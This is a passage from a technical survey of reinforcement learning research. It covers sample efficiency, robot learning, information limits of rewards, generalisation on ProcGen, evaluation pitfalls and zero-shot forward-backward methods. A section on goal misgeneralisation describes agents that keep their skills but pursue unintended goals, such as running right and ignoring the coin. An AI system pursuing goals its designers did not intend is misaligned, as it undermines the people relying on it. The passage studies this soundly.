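The worst of these is *Private Eye*, in which the player is a detective searching a city. EASimulus scores 100 and the human 69,571, which gives a normalised score of about 0.001. None of the other agents Peng and colleagues compared scored above 115. In *Seaquest*, EASimulus scores 1,406 and the human 42,055. Scores this low barely affect the mean, because they can lower a game's normalised score only from 1, the human level, to about 0, while success in *Breakout* adds more than 7.

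The selection of games also favours current methods. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, none of the 26 games requires advanced exploration or memory. *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, is not among them. Good results on Atari 100k therefore show that an agent can learn quickly from rewards it comes across easily, but they provide much less evidence about how it would cope with sparse rewards.

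### When steps are cheap

Sample efficiency may hardly matter where a good simulator exists. A graphics processor can update thousands of simulated robots at once, since the calculation is much the same for each. In *A GPU-Parallel Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 environments covering 40 robot-arm tasks on one processor, at a combined rate of about 7,500 steps a second. A billion steps at that rate takes about 37 hours, while a single real arm acting ten times a second would need more than three years.

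More copies of each task also gave better policies in the same wall-clock time. With 50 demonstrations per task, one policy averaged a 90.1 per cent success rate across the 40 tasks. A policy trained on four tasks entirely in simulation succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time on a physical arm without further training.

But simulators make each step easier to collect without reducing the number of steps an algorithm needs. Someone also has to build a simulator accurate enough for the task, and nobody has one for a company's next ten years or for the effects of a new drug. A car can't learn to avoid crashes by having thousands of real ones. On physical robots, as *RL Token* (2026) puts it, "every failure consumes effort and wear", and a robot often has only a few hours to practise.

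### Practice on real robots

Robots can now learn some tasks in far less time than that. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot on eight tasks, including threading a string of lights and plugging it in, hitting a pool ball into a pocket, and putting a flower in a wine bottle. The robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts at every task, after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice with reinforcement learning.

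The robot started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. If the model could not already do a task reasonably well, people demonstrated the task until the model succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the robot only for completing the task. At each decision, the large model proposed several short sequences of movements, a smaller network suggested adjustments to them, and the robot carried out whichever version had the highest estimated value. A person could take over when the robot went wrong, and the robot learned from those corrections too.

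The 19.1 minutes therefore exclude the model's pretraining and the demonstrations. Thirty successes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, since a robot that fails one attempt in ten would still have such a run about 4 per cent of the time.

Fast learning becomes harder when objects can start in many places. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, point out that several leading systems got their best results when starting positions varied by only centimetres, so a few episodes covered almost every case. They widened the range of starting positions in a simulated task and retrained two such systems. The success rate fell from 84 to 0 per cent for RLPD, which learns from demonstrations and its own practice, and from 94 to 2 per cent for HiL-SERL, which also learns from human corrections.

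Another experiment compared HiL-SERL with a newer method on real robots, with widely varied starting positions. In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026), each method had 160 minutes of training per task, followed by 20 test attempts:

| Task | HiL-SERL | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up and place a tennis ball | 60% | 80% |
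| Pick up and place a banana | 60% | 90% |
| Reset a pot | 0% | 55% |
| Average | 40% | 75% |

Better use of practice time can raise these rates. Ankile and colleagues found that 95 per cent of one policy's failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. They started many of the next practice episodes at positions where the robot had just failed, and the rest at positions it had tried least. Together with a value function that also learned from failed attempts, this raised final success rates on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over a method that only imitated people's demonstrations and corrections.

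### How much one episode can teach

There is also a mathematical limit on how much an agent can learn from a reward. A pass-or-fail reward has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information per episode. It usually carries less, because a result the agent could have predicted teaches it little. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information per episode is

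H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the reward shows only whether an episode succeeded, the average information per episode depends on the probability of success, p. It is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent. When p is 1 per cent, a success carries 6.64 bits but happens only once in 100 episodes, and each failure carries about 0.015 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits. When p is one in a million, the agent needs about 47,000 episodes to get one bit.

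Text gives a language model much more information than a pass-or-fail reward does. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that a model can gain up to 16 bits from each token (a word or part of a word) early in its training on text, and about 3 bits for most of that training. As a rough check, Ord divides GPT-4's estimated capacity of 3 × 10¹³ bits by the roughly 10¹³ tokens in its training data, which gives about 3 bits per token. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text provide up to 30,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward for a 10,000-token attempt at a problem provides at most one bit.

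This makes it puzzling that reinforcement learning improves language models so quickly. Beren Millidge, who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, offers an explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Most of the information in text is about which word comes next, and only a little of it helps with any particular task. The reward provides far fewer bits, but they are all about success. Millidge argues this is why reinforcement learning works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives the model a signal on every token.

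A few bits of information can be enough to choose among things a model can already do. Ten bits can single out one of 1,024 strategies. Millidge says that language models often make strong gains within ten updates, although each update uses rewards from many attempts.

Millidge calls the explanation speculative and does not measure how useful each bit is. The explanation also does not change the original argument about learning from scratch, where reinforcement learning "still faces a fundamental paucity of bits". Millidge credits Patel with the point that a model has to succeed reasonably often before it can learn much from the reward. The results from the robots that Dong and colleagues trained are consistent with this. At a success rate of 40 per cent, each attempt provides about 0.97 bits, 12 times as much as at 1 per cent, and the human corrections provided still more information.

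The one-bit limit applies only to a single pass-or-fail reward. Craftax has 67 achievements, so an episode can have 67 yes-or-no outcomes instead of one. An agent can also learn from what it observes, even without a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu and colleagues treat data efficiency as a question of what information an agent should look for and what it should keep. A robot that drops a cup gets a reward of 0, but its cameras still record how the cup slipped, and a world model can learn from that. In Byrnes's example of the $1 billion account, the reward would provide at most one bit after years of decisions, so the agent would have to learn almost everything about business from its observations or know it at the start.

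## Does learned behaviour work in places it was not trained on?

An agent that always starts on the same level can get a high return by memorising a list of moves, but the list will be useless on a different level. Such an agent would not meet Byrnes's standard, which includes succeeding at unfamiliar tasks on the first attempt.

Researchers measure how well an agent's learned behaviour generalises by training it on one set of levels and testing it, without further learning, on levels it has never seen. The reward function stays the same, but the layout, appearance or physics changes. The generalisation gap is the agent's return on the training levels minus its return on the unseen ones.

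### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun for this kind of test. A character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward is for reaching the coin. A program generates each level from a number, so it can make a practically endless supply of levels.

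The researchers trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps each, on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited number. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Penalising large weights and masking random patches of the image both improved performance on new levels. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more, presumably because the random actions kept it from relying on a memorised route.

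A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released ProcGen, a set of 16 such games that includes CoinRun (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the return on the training levels. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think that varied levels act as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

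Researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on the first level, and the agent moved on to the next whenever it succeeded. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels. When the researchers then shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Atari games resemble this fixed-order setup, so a high Atari score is weak evidence that an agent could play even a slightly different version of the same game.

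### Better results from 200 levels

Most ProcGen research now uses an easier version of the games, with 200 training levels and 25 million training steps. To average across games, researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is about the highest possible and 0 is about the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. On this scale, the original PPO agent averages 0.33 on held-out levels.

The highest average in these comparisons is 0.64, which Jesson and Jiang (2024) reported in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*. They started from VSOP, which scored 0.42. VSOP is a policy-gradient method that explores by randomly switching off parts of its network. They gave the network the last 16 frames instead of one, changed it to detect patterns across time as well as space, and doubled its width. A smaller version with eight frames also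 improved VSOP, but it did not help PPO and made PPO worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO doesn't collect varied enough experience to benefit from a better network.

Some network changes do help PPO. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) averaged each of the network's visual features over the whole image, so an object's exact position matters less. This raised the score on held-out levels by 17 per cent, with 35 per cent fewer weights.

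Progress is uneven across the games. The Q-learning agent that Chen and colleagues tested on Atari 100k averages 0.40 on ProcGen. It gained most in games with frequent rewards and much less in three with sparse ones, including *Maze* and *Heist*. In *Maze*, a mouse has to find cheese, and in *Heist*, the player has to collect coloured keys and open the matching locks to reach a gem. According to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), these two are the hardest ProcGen games to generalise in, and until 2023 no method did much better on their new levels than walking at random.

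Zisselman and colleagues found that the behaviour an agent learns from can matter as much as the algorithm. They asked people to play 200 levels of each game, with some players seeing the whole maze and others seeing only the area around their character. A network that imitated the players with the restricted view did significantly better on new levels, although the network could see the whole maze in both cases. Those players had to search for the cheese they had to reach, which taught the network a method that works in any maze, while players who could see the cheese walked straight to it and taught the network a route.

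This experiment used imitation, but Zisselman and other researchers had reported a similar result for reinforcement learning in 2023. In their work, certain exploratory behaviour generalised better than behaviour that maximised reward. The policy with the highest return on the training levels may therefore be the wrong one to use on a new level.

How well agents handle new levels also depends on which levels they trained on. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested agents on hand-designed levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. On 12 of these levels, agents that had practised on randomly generated levels never succeeded, while agents trained with a method called ACCEL solved about 65 per cent on average. ACCEL keeps the practice levels on which the agent seems to have most room to improve, and creates new ones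 by making small changes to them.

### What random play would score

A generalisation gap is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent that had learned nothing would score. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight ProcGen games for 8 million steps, then tested them on 100 held-out levels. To find the score without learning, Keshari also had a program choose random actions on the same levels.

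There are two ways to test a PPO policy. The tester can sample actions from its probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable action. These are the average returns on held-out levels in five of the games:

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *StarPilot* | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| *FruitBot* | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| *CoinRun* | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
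| *Miner* | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| *Heist* | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In *Miner*, the same network scores 5.1 times as much as random play when it samples its actions, but about half as much as random play when it always takes its most probable action. One plausible reason is that the agent gets stuck when it doesn't sample. Suppose the policy gives left a probability of 40 per cent and right 35 per cent in a corridor with a wall on the left. An agent that always takes its most probable action will walk into the wall until the episode ends, while one that samples will soon go right.

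Keshari also tested whether duplicate actions were the cause. Several of ProcGen's 15 actions do the same thing, so the most likely move may not be chosen if its probability is split among them. Adding these probabilities together before choosing did not raise the scores. In *FruitBot*, taking the most probable action scored better than sampling, so no single correction converts scores from one method into scores from the other.

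*Heist* pays 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise. A return of 2.88 therefore means that the agent completed about 29 per cent of the held-out levels, compared with 32 per cent for random play. Keshari trained further agents on this game for 25 million steps. With sampled actions, the returns were these:

| *Heist* | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
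| PPO, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| PPO, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

With the longer training, agents completed 69 per cent of the levels they had practised on, but no more of the new ones than random play did. They scored 6.94 points on the practised levels and 3.00 on the new ones. Random play also earns 3 points, as the first row shows, so the agents kept 43 per cent of their score but there is no sign that any skill carried over. In *StarPilot*, a space shooter, the gap between training and new levels was 2.11 points after 25 million steps. Agents scored about 30 on the training levels, where random play gets only a point or two, so nearly everything they had learned still worked on new levels.

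The gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels can shrink because the agent got worse. In *Heist* after 8 million training steps, switching from sampled actions to the most probable action cuts the gap from 1.54 to 0.71, but only because the agent then does worse than random play on both sets of levels.

An audit of the code behind twelve ProcGen papers found that eleven test on held-out levels, and that all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. Nine of them do so without setting it explicitly in the test code. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) instead has agents always take the top action when it evaluates them on their training levels. Two papers can therefore report results for "PPO on ProcGen" that describe different behaviour, though Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. The usual ProcGen scale doesn't supply the missing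 comparison either, since its zero point is not random play, which scores −0.34 in *CoinRun*.

The main weakness of Keshari's study is the small training budget. After 8 million steps the agents averaged 0.19 on the ProcGen scale, well below the original PPO agent's 0.33. They also trained without the usual rescaling of rewards. Better-trained policies often put more probability on a single action, which would make the two ways of testing agree more closely. The longer runs also used 256 copies of the game instead of 16, so training time was not the only difference. The *Heist* result is probably more general, since the PPO agents from 2019 also had a final return of about 2 on new levels of the easy version.

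### Unfamiliar buildings

ProcGen levels differ mainly in layout and appearance. Physical systems also differ in how they respond to the same action. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO agents in simulated environments with one set of physical properties. The agents' returns were stable in the training environment but stayed low in tests with a different mass, friction or gravity.

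Heating is a practical case, because every building warms up and cools down differently. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, generated 6,000 simulated buildings of six types, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices. An agent controls equipment such as fans and air heating. In the simplest task the reward at each step is

r = −(actual temperature − target temperature)²

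averaged over the building's zones. Being one degree off costs 1 point, and being three degrees off costs 9. The benchmark can also change the reward instead of the building, which is a separate problem.

The researchers compared three kinds of PPO agent on 100 test houses over a simulated winter. Each specialist trained for 4 million steps on the house where it was tested. A generalist trained for the same number of steps on other houses, with a new one in each episode. A second generalist also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction.

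The specialists did best by a wide margin, though giving a generalist extra facts closed part of the gap. All three kinds of agent usually kept the temperature near the target. The specialists were consistent, but both generalists failed badly in a few of the 100 houses. An average hides these failures, which matter a great deal to the people living in those houses.

Generalising across types of building is harder still, because they have different numbers of sensors and controls. Taboga and colleagues handled this with a network that processes each zone and each piece of equipment as a separate item. They trained one policy on four types of building for a million steps and tested it on 20 buildings it had not seen. The policy beat a conventional rule-based controller in some of them.

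Poor transfer may not be the only reason it did not beat the controller everywhere. The researchers also trained PPO separately on each of eight shops, for four versions of the task in two seasons. When tested on the same shop they had trained in, these agents beat the conventional controller in only 2 of 64 comparisons. The controller was a strong baseline because the researchers had tuned it on the test buildings. But if PPO could not learn a good policy for a single shop, it had little useful behaviour to transfer to others.

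### Skilled behaviour with a different goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that runs right and ignores the coin earns as much reward as one that heads for the coin. The two agents would behave differently only if someone moved the coin, so testing them on held-out levels from the same generator would not reveal the difference, and the generalisation gap could be zero for both.

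*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigated which goal an agent pursues in places it was not trained on. The agents moved through small mazes, each containing one object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and each step that did not reach it gave a reward of −0.1. This reward fits several goals equally well, including "go to crosses", "go to red things" and "go to any object".

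The researchers used 12 objects, made from three colours and four shapes, and trained one agent on each for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object for another 3 million steps, for a total of 108 agents. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, some of which included colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

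The agents had not been trained to choose between objects, but their choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had set aside for testing. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did.

Agents also still favoured features of their first object after the second round of training, even when the second object lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about whatever was new. For example, an agent trained first on a red cross and then on a black cross would learn little about black. The order of training could therefore change which objects an agent pursued.

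The mazes with two objects had no right answer, so the agents' choices in them were not mistakes in the usual sense. The mazes and networks were also very small. But the experiment shows that a high return in training doesn't determine what an agent will pursue elsewhere. The agent's whole training history affects what it pursues, including rewards it no longer receives. Brown and Young could predict the agents' preferences well from their training histories by simulating how a few hidden variables change during training. They point out that companies also train their most advanced AI systems in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the systems' values.

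### Do improvements to algorithms carry over?

The same question arises for algorithms. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that every paper about a new reinforcement learning algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, explicitly or implicitly. Few people need a better Atari player, so readers want to know whether the improvement will also work on another problem, usually one the paper doesn't mention.

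Vinitsky says image recognition had an easier time than reinforcement learning because its standard test, ImageNet, was close to problems that people wanted to solve. Reinforcement learning is supposed to work on everything, so it has no such test. Researchers don't know what to conclude from benchmark scores, so they take the idea from a paper and ignore the results, and the field never agrees on which algorithms are better. PPO persists because people have seen it succeed in games, robotics and language models. A few other techniques, such as tree search, have become standard, but each came with a breakthrough that nobody could ignore. Vinitsky's main remedy is to test algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks.

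In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues tried Rainbow, a strong version of Q-learning, on the ProcGen games. With its default settings, it learned almost nothing. After they adapted it, it beat PPO in several games but was much less consistent. Trumpp and colleagues tried PPO on ProcGen with two techniques that other researchers had developed for Q-learning agents. One removes weights during training, and the other resets inactive units. Neither improved PPO's results.

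Results have also failed to accumulate in the way Vinitsky describes. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared their ProcGen average of 0.40 only with PPO's 0.33, although Jesson and Jiang had reported 0.64 nearly two years earlier. It isn't clear how far apart the two newer results are, because Jesson and Jiang's code averages returns over recent episodes while the policy is still changing, whereas Chen and colleagues tested their agent with exploration switched off.

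But some improvements do carry over. Dreamer worked on more than 150 tasks with one configuration, and Chen and colleagues' method beat PPO on ProcGen as well as doing well on Atari. The strongest evidence against a sweeping version of Vinitsky's argument is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl*. Its update rule, the part of an algorithm that turns experience into changes in the agent, was not designed by hand. It is itself a neural network, which the researchers trained as follows:

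1. Many agents play different games, and all of them learn by using the same update rule.
2. The researchers estimate how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' performance.
3. They change the rule in the direction that improves performance, and repeat the process.

Oh and colleagues trained a rule on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents on ProcGen and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They later tested it on NetHack, Sokoban and Crafter, a simpler relative of Craftax. The rule beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on a number of these benchmarks. A second rule, trained on ProcGen and DMLab-30 as well as Atari, performed better.

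An improvement found on Atari can therefore help in very different games. This answers the claim that benchmark gains don't transfer, but not most of Vinitsky's complaint, which is mainly about what readers can conclude from a typical paper. Researchers usually develop an algorithm on the same benchmarks they report, but Oh and colleagues reported results on benchmarks that weren't used to train the rule, which is the equivalent of held-out levels for an algorithm. Those benchmarks were all games or simulated worlds, so the results are little evidence of how the rule would do on a robot or a language model.

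Only DiscoRL's learning rule carried over to new games. Each agent still had to learn its game from experience, so DiscoRL does not show that behaviour learned in one game works in another. Learning a rule also does not guarantee a good one. *GREMLIN* (2026) trained an update rule on randomly generated artificial games, with a limited computing budget. The rule improved, but DQN, by then more than a decade old, still did better on most of the test games.

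Researchers may also keep using PPO for a more practical reason. Hafner and colleagues note that specialised algorithms often outperform PPO, but that finding new settings for an algorithm when moving it to a very different kind of task, such as from video games to robots, takes a lot of effort, expertise and computation. A researcher with a new problem could believe every published benchmark result and still choose PPO to avoid that work.

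## Can one agent be trained to maximise any reward it is later given?

Even with DiscoRL's rule, each agent had to train on its own game's reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is a more ambitious approach, and the most literal way to maximise an arbitrary reward. The agent first learns about an environment without any reward. It is then given a reward function and has to act well with no further training or planning. Researchers call an agent built for this a behavioural foundation model.

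Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that training such an agent is easy if practicality doesn't matter. A designer could list every possible reward function to some precision and train a policy for each. But if each square of the nine-square grid can give a reward from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the list already has 11⁹ entries, or about 2.4 billion. A practical method has to exploit what the tasks have in common. For example, a robot that can get from the door to the table and from the table to the window can combine the two routes to get from the door to the window.

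### Counting future visits

The starting point is a way to separate the reward from everything else. For a given policy, let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of future visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s, with each visit discounted for its delay. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = sum over all states s′ of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

M depends on the environment and the policy, but not on the reward, so an agent can learn M first and multiply it by any reward function later.

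M has an entry for every pair of states, which is far too many if the states are camera images. It also evaluates only one policy, which may be poor for the new reward.

Successor features address the first difficulty by describing each state with a short list of numbers, called features, φ(s). The agent learns to predict the discounted future total of each feature, ψ(s, a). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w · φ(s), then Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a). For a delivery robot, the features might be parcels delivered and energy used. Suppose the robot predicts totals of three parcels and ten units of energy for an action. If each parcel adds 1 to the reward and each unit of energy subtracts 0.1, the action is worth 2. The same prediction gives a value of −2 if each unit of energy subtracts 0.5 instead.

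To address the second difficulty, the agent learns a family of policies by training with random weights w. When a reward function arrives, linear regression finds the weights that fit it best, and the agent follows the corresponding policy. However, the agent can't respond to anything the features leave out. For example, the delivery robot above can't represent a penalty for frightening pedestrians.

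### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features in advance. Their method trains two neural networks together. The forward network, F, summarises where the agent will go, and the backward network, B, summarises how a state can be reached. Multiplying their outputs gives an estimate of future visits:

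M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which state s′ appears, and z is a list of d numbers that identifies a policy. In training, the agent picks random values of z and adjusts F and B using a rule like the one in Q-learning. The discounted visits to s′ from now on must equal any visit on the next step plus γ times the visits from the next state onwards. Every step leads to some state, so the agent always has something to learn from, even if the reward it is later given is sparse.

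When someone supplies a reward function, the agent computes

z = E[r(s)B(s)]

which is the average of B over the training data, with each state weighted by its reward. In every state, it then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

A small example shows how this works. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, test the method in an environment with three states, which we can think of as a lobby and two rooms. In the lobby, the agent can wait, go left or go right. Once it enters a room, it stays there for ever. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the three states appear equally often in the data. One exact solution uses these values for B:

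B(lobby) = (3, 0, 0), B(left) = (0, 3, 0), B(right) = (0, 0, 3)

F(s, a, z) then lists the discounted future visits to the lobby, the left room and the right room. Going left gives (0, 10, 0), because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The first reward is 1 for each step in the left room. Averaging r(s)B(s) over the three states gives z = (0, 1, 0). The second reward is 1 for each step in the left room and 2 for each step in the right room, so z = (0, 1, 2).

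| Action in the lobby | F, first reward | F · z | F, second reward | F · z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | (1, 9, 0) | 9 | (1, 0, 9) | 18 |
| Go left | (0, 10, 0) | **10** | (0, 10, 0) | 10 |
| Go right | (0, 0, 10) | 0 | (0, 0, 10) | **20** |

The agent goes left for the first reward and right for the second, without learning anything in between. F for waiting differs between the two rewards because it depends on what the agent does after it waits, so F needs z as an input.

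### What the guarantee covers

Touati and Ollivier proved that if F and B are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward function. With this choice of z, F · z equals the value of each action under that policy. The policy takes the action with the highest value in every state, and any policy that does this is optimal.

The guarantee weakens gradually if F and B are slightly wrong. If their estimate is off by at most ε on average, the agent loses at most 3ε × r_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward. No policy can earn more than r_max / (1 − γ), so with an error of 0.01 the agent loses at most 3 per cent of that maximum.

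However, Zheng and colleagues proved that an exact solution needs a z with at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions, if the reward can depend on both. If the states are continuous, as they are for a robot, z would have to be infinitely long. With any shorter z, the predicted values are arbitrarily far off for some rewards.

In the three-room example, suppose z has only one number and B gives the left and right rooms the same value. A reward of 1 on the left and −1 on the right then averages out to z = 0, so every action looks equally good. Touati and Ollivier expected a short z to preserve broad, long-range differences in reward and blur local ones. In a maze where only the goal square itself gave a reward, their agent with a z of 25 numbers often stopped right next to the goal.

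Many useful families of rewards need far fewer features than the worst case. Touati and colleagues show that four well-chosen features are enough to reach any chosen square on a two-dimensional grid, whether the grid has a hundred squares or a million. But four features cannot describe every way of assigning rewards to those squares.

The training data also limit what the agent can do. F and B summarise those data, so the agent has no reliable way to reach a part of the environment that the data barely cover. Touati and Ollivier say that their method does not solve exploration.

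Exploration can become a problem again when the agent is given a reward. If the designer can write the reward as a formula or point to a goal state, the agent can compute z immediately. If the reward is only a signal from the environment, the agent has to collect samples of it first. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 samples for most of their tasks. If only one state in a million has a nonzero reward, 10,000 random samples will all be zero 99 per cent of the time, in which case z will be zero too. In Byrnes's example of the $1 billion account, the reward is easy to write down, but an agent would need data showing how businesses reach such a balance.

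### From mazes to a humanoid

Touati and Ollivier tested their method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the game *Ms. Pacman*. With a long enough z, it reached goals about as reliably as versions of DQN trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it could also be given tasks that those agents could not, such as avoiding forbidden places or heading for the nearer of two goals. In *Ms. Pacman*, they simplified the problem by giving B only the character's position. The method could then handle any reward that depends only on that position, but not, for example, a reward for eating a ghost.

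The 2022 tests used 13 tasks with simulated walking robots and a maze. Touati and colleagues compared the forward-backward agent with TD3, an off-policy algorithm trained separately on each reward, using the same data. The forward-backward agent averaged 81 per cent of TD3's score. They also tried successor features with ten automatic ways of choosing the features, but only one worked consistently, averaging 74 per cent.

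Controlling a humanoid is a much harder test. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's model, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated humanoid body by setting 69 numbers 30 times a second. Random exploration would mostly produce falls, so they added 29 hours of recorded human movement and trained the policies to visit similar poses as well as to maximise F · z.

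They then gave the model 45 reward functions for movements at different speeds and heights. It averaged 61 per cent of the score that TD3 agents achieved when trained from scratch on each reward, and a larger version reached 72 per cent. Computing z and running a 300-step episode took about 12 seconds. Planning each move in the true simulator scored 18 per cent higher than the smaller model but took at least half an hour per episode.

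Meta Motivo's lower return may exaggerate how much less useful it is than TD3. Fifty people watched clips of both kinds of agent and judged that they performed the intended movement about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of comparisons, and TD3 in 4 per cent. The rewards did not specify natural movement, so TD3 was not trained to produce it. But a bias towards human movement is a handicap if the goal is to maximise any reward the agent is given. Meta Motivo struggled with rewards for movements unlike the recordings it was trained on, such as movements on the ground. It also senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a building or pick anything up.

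### Progress in 2026

F and the policy depend on each other, so the target keeps changing during training. Zheng and colleagues showed that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason. When they trained the method on the three-state environment, it still had not reached a correct solution after 100,000 updates.

Their remedy, one-step FB, estimates future visits only for the fixed policy that collected the data. It settled on its own correct solution within 40,000 updates. However, the agent makes only one round of improvement on that policy, and reaching the best policy may take many. The simpler method still often did better than the original FB. Its average return was 645, compared with 246, on four tasks with a four-legged robot, but 379, compared with 400, on four tasks with a two-legged walker.

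Other researchers have simplified the method. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports competitive results from features trained only to predict the next state, with an added term that keeps the features from all becoming the same. *ABI* (2026) drops the policy network that takes z as input and instead uses its learned values to choose among actions proposed by an existing policy.

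The step that turns a reward into z is another weak point. The usual regression fits the reward on average, so if only a few states have high rewards, it can fit the many low-reward states well and the high-reward ones badly. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts z so that the highest-reward states stand out from the rest, while staying close to the original fit. This takes about a second and leaves the networks unchanged.

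They tested the change on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal. These are some of the success rates for forward-backward representations and for TD-JEPA, a newer method that learns by predicting its own internal description of the future:

| Task | Forward-backward, usual fit | Forward-backward, adjusted | TD-JEPA, usual fit | TD-JEPA, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
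| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 77.5% | 88.8% | 63.1% | 83.2% |
| Robot arm with one cube | 50.4% | 54.0% | 20.3% | 55.9% |
| Robot arm with two cubes | 1.9% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Average of nine tasks | 40.8% | 44.8% | 32.6% | 45.3% |

The adjustment also improved results on 42 of Meta Motivo's 45 rewards. Some agents therefore already had better policies than the usual fit found. But neither method achieves much on tasks with two cubes, and choosing a better z will not help if none of the learned policies can do the task.

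A longer z did not reliably help either. With another way of learning features, the success rate in the medium maze fell from 74.3 per cent when z had 50 numbers to 9.2 per cent when it had 500. The adjusted fit still reached 79.6 per cent with 500 numbers, so the main problem was finding the right z among so many possibilities.

Results from different papers are hard to combine. Tu and colleagues' forward-backward agent succeeded about half the time with one cube, while Zheng and colleagues report a 2 per cent success rate for theirs. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because results in earlier papers conflicted on the same benchmarks.

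All of these agents are also designed to stay in the environment they trained in. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent for one fixed environment. An agent given a new reward in a new building would have to handle the new reward and also solve the problem of generalising to new levels.

### Training on many named tasks

Another approach is to train one agent on so many rewards that a new reward is likely to resemble one it has trained on. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduces MMBench, a set of 200 tasks in ten groups, including robot arms, walking robots and Atari games. The paper's agent, Newt, learns a world model of all the tasks and uses it to plan. It trains for 100 million steps in total, or about 500,000 per task.

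Newt is given each task as a written instruction, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location". It needs the instruction because some tasks look identical at the start. For example, a scene with a robot arm in front of a desk doesn't show which object the arm should move. Newt receives each task's reward during training, but unlike a forward-backward agent, it doesn't take a reward function as an input.

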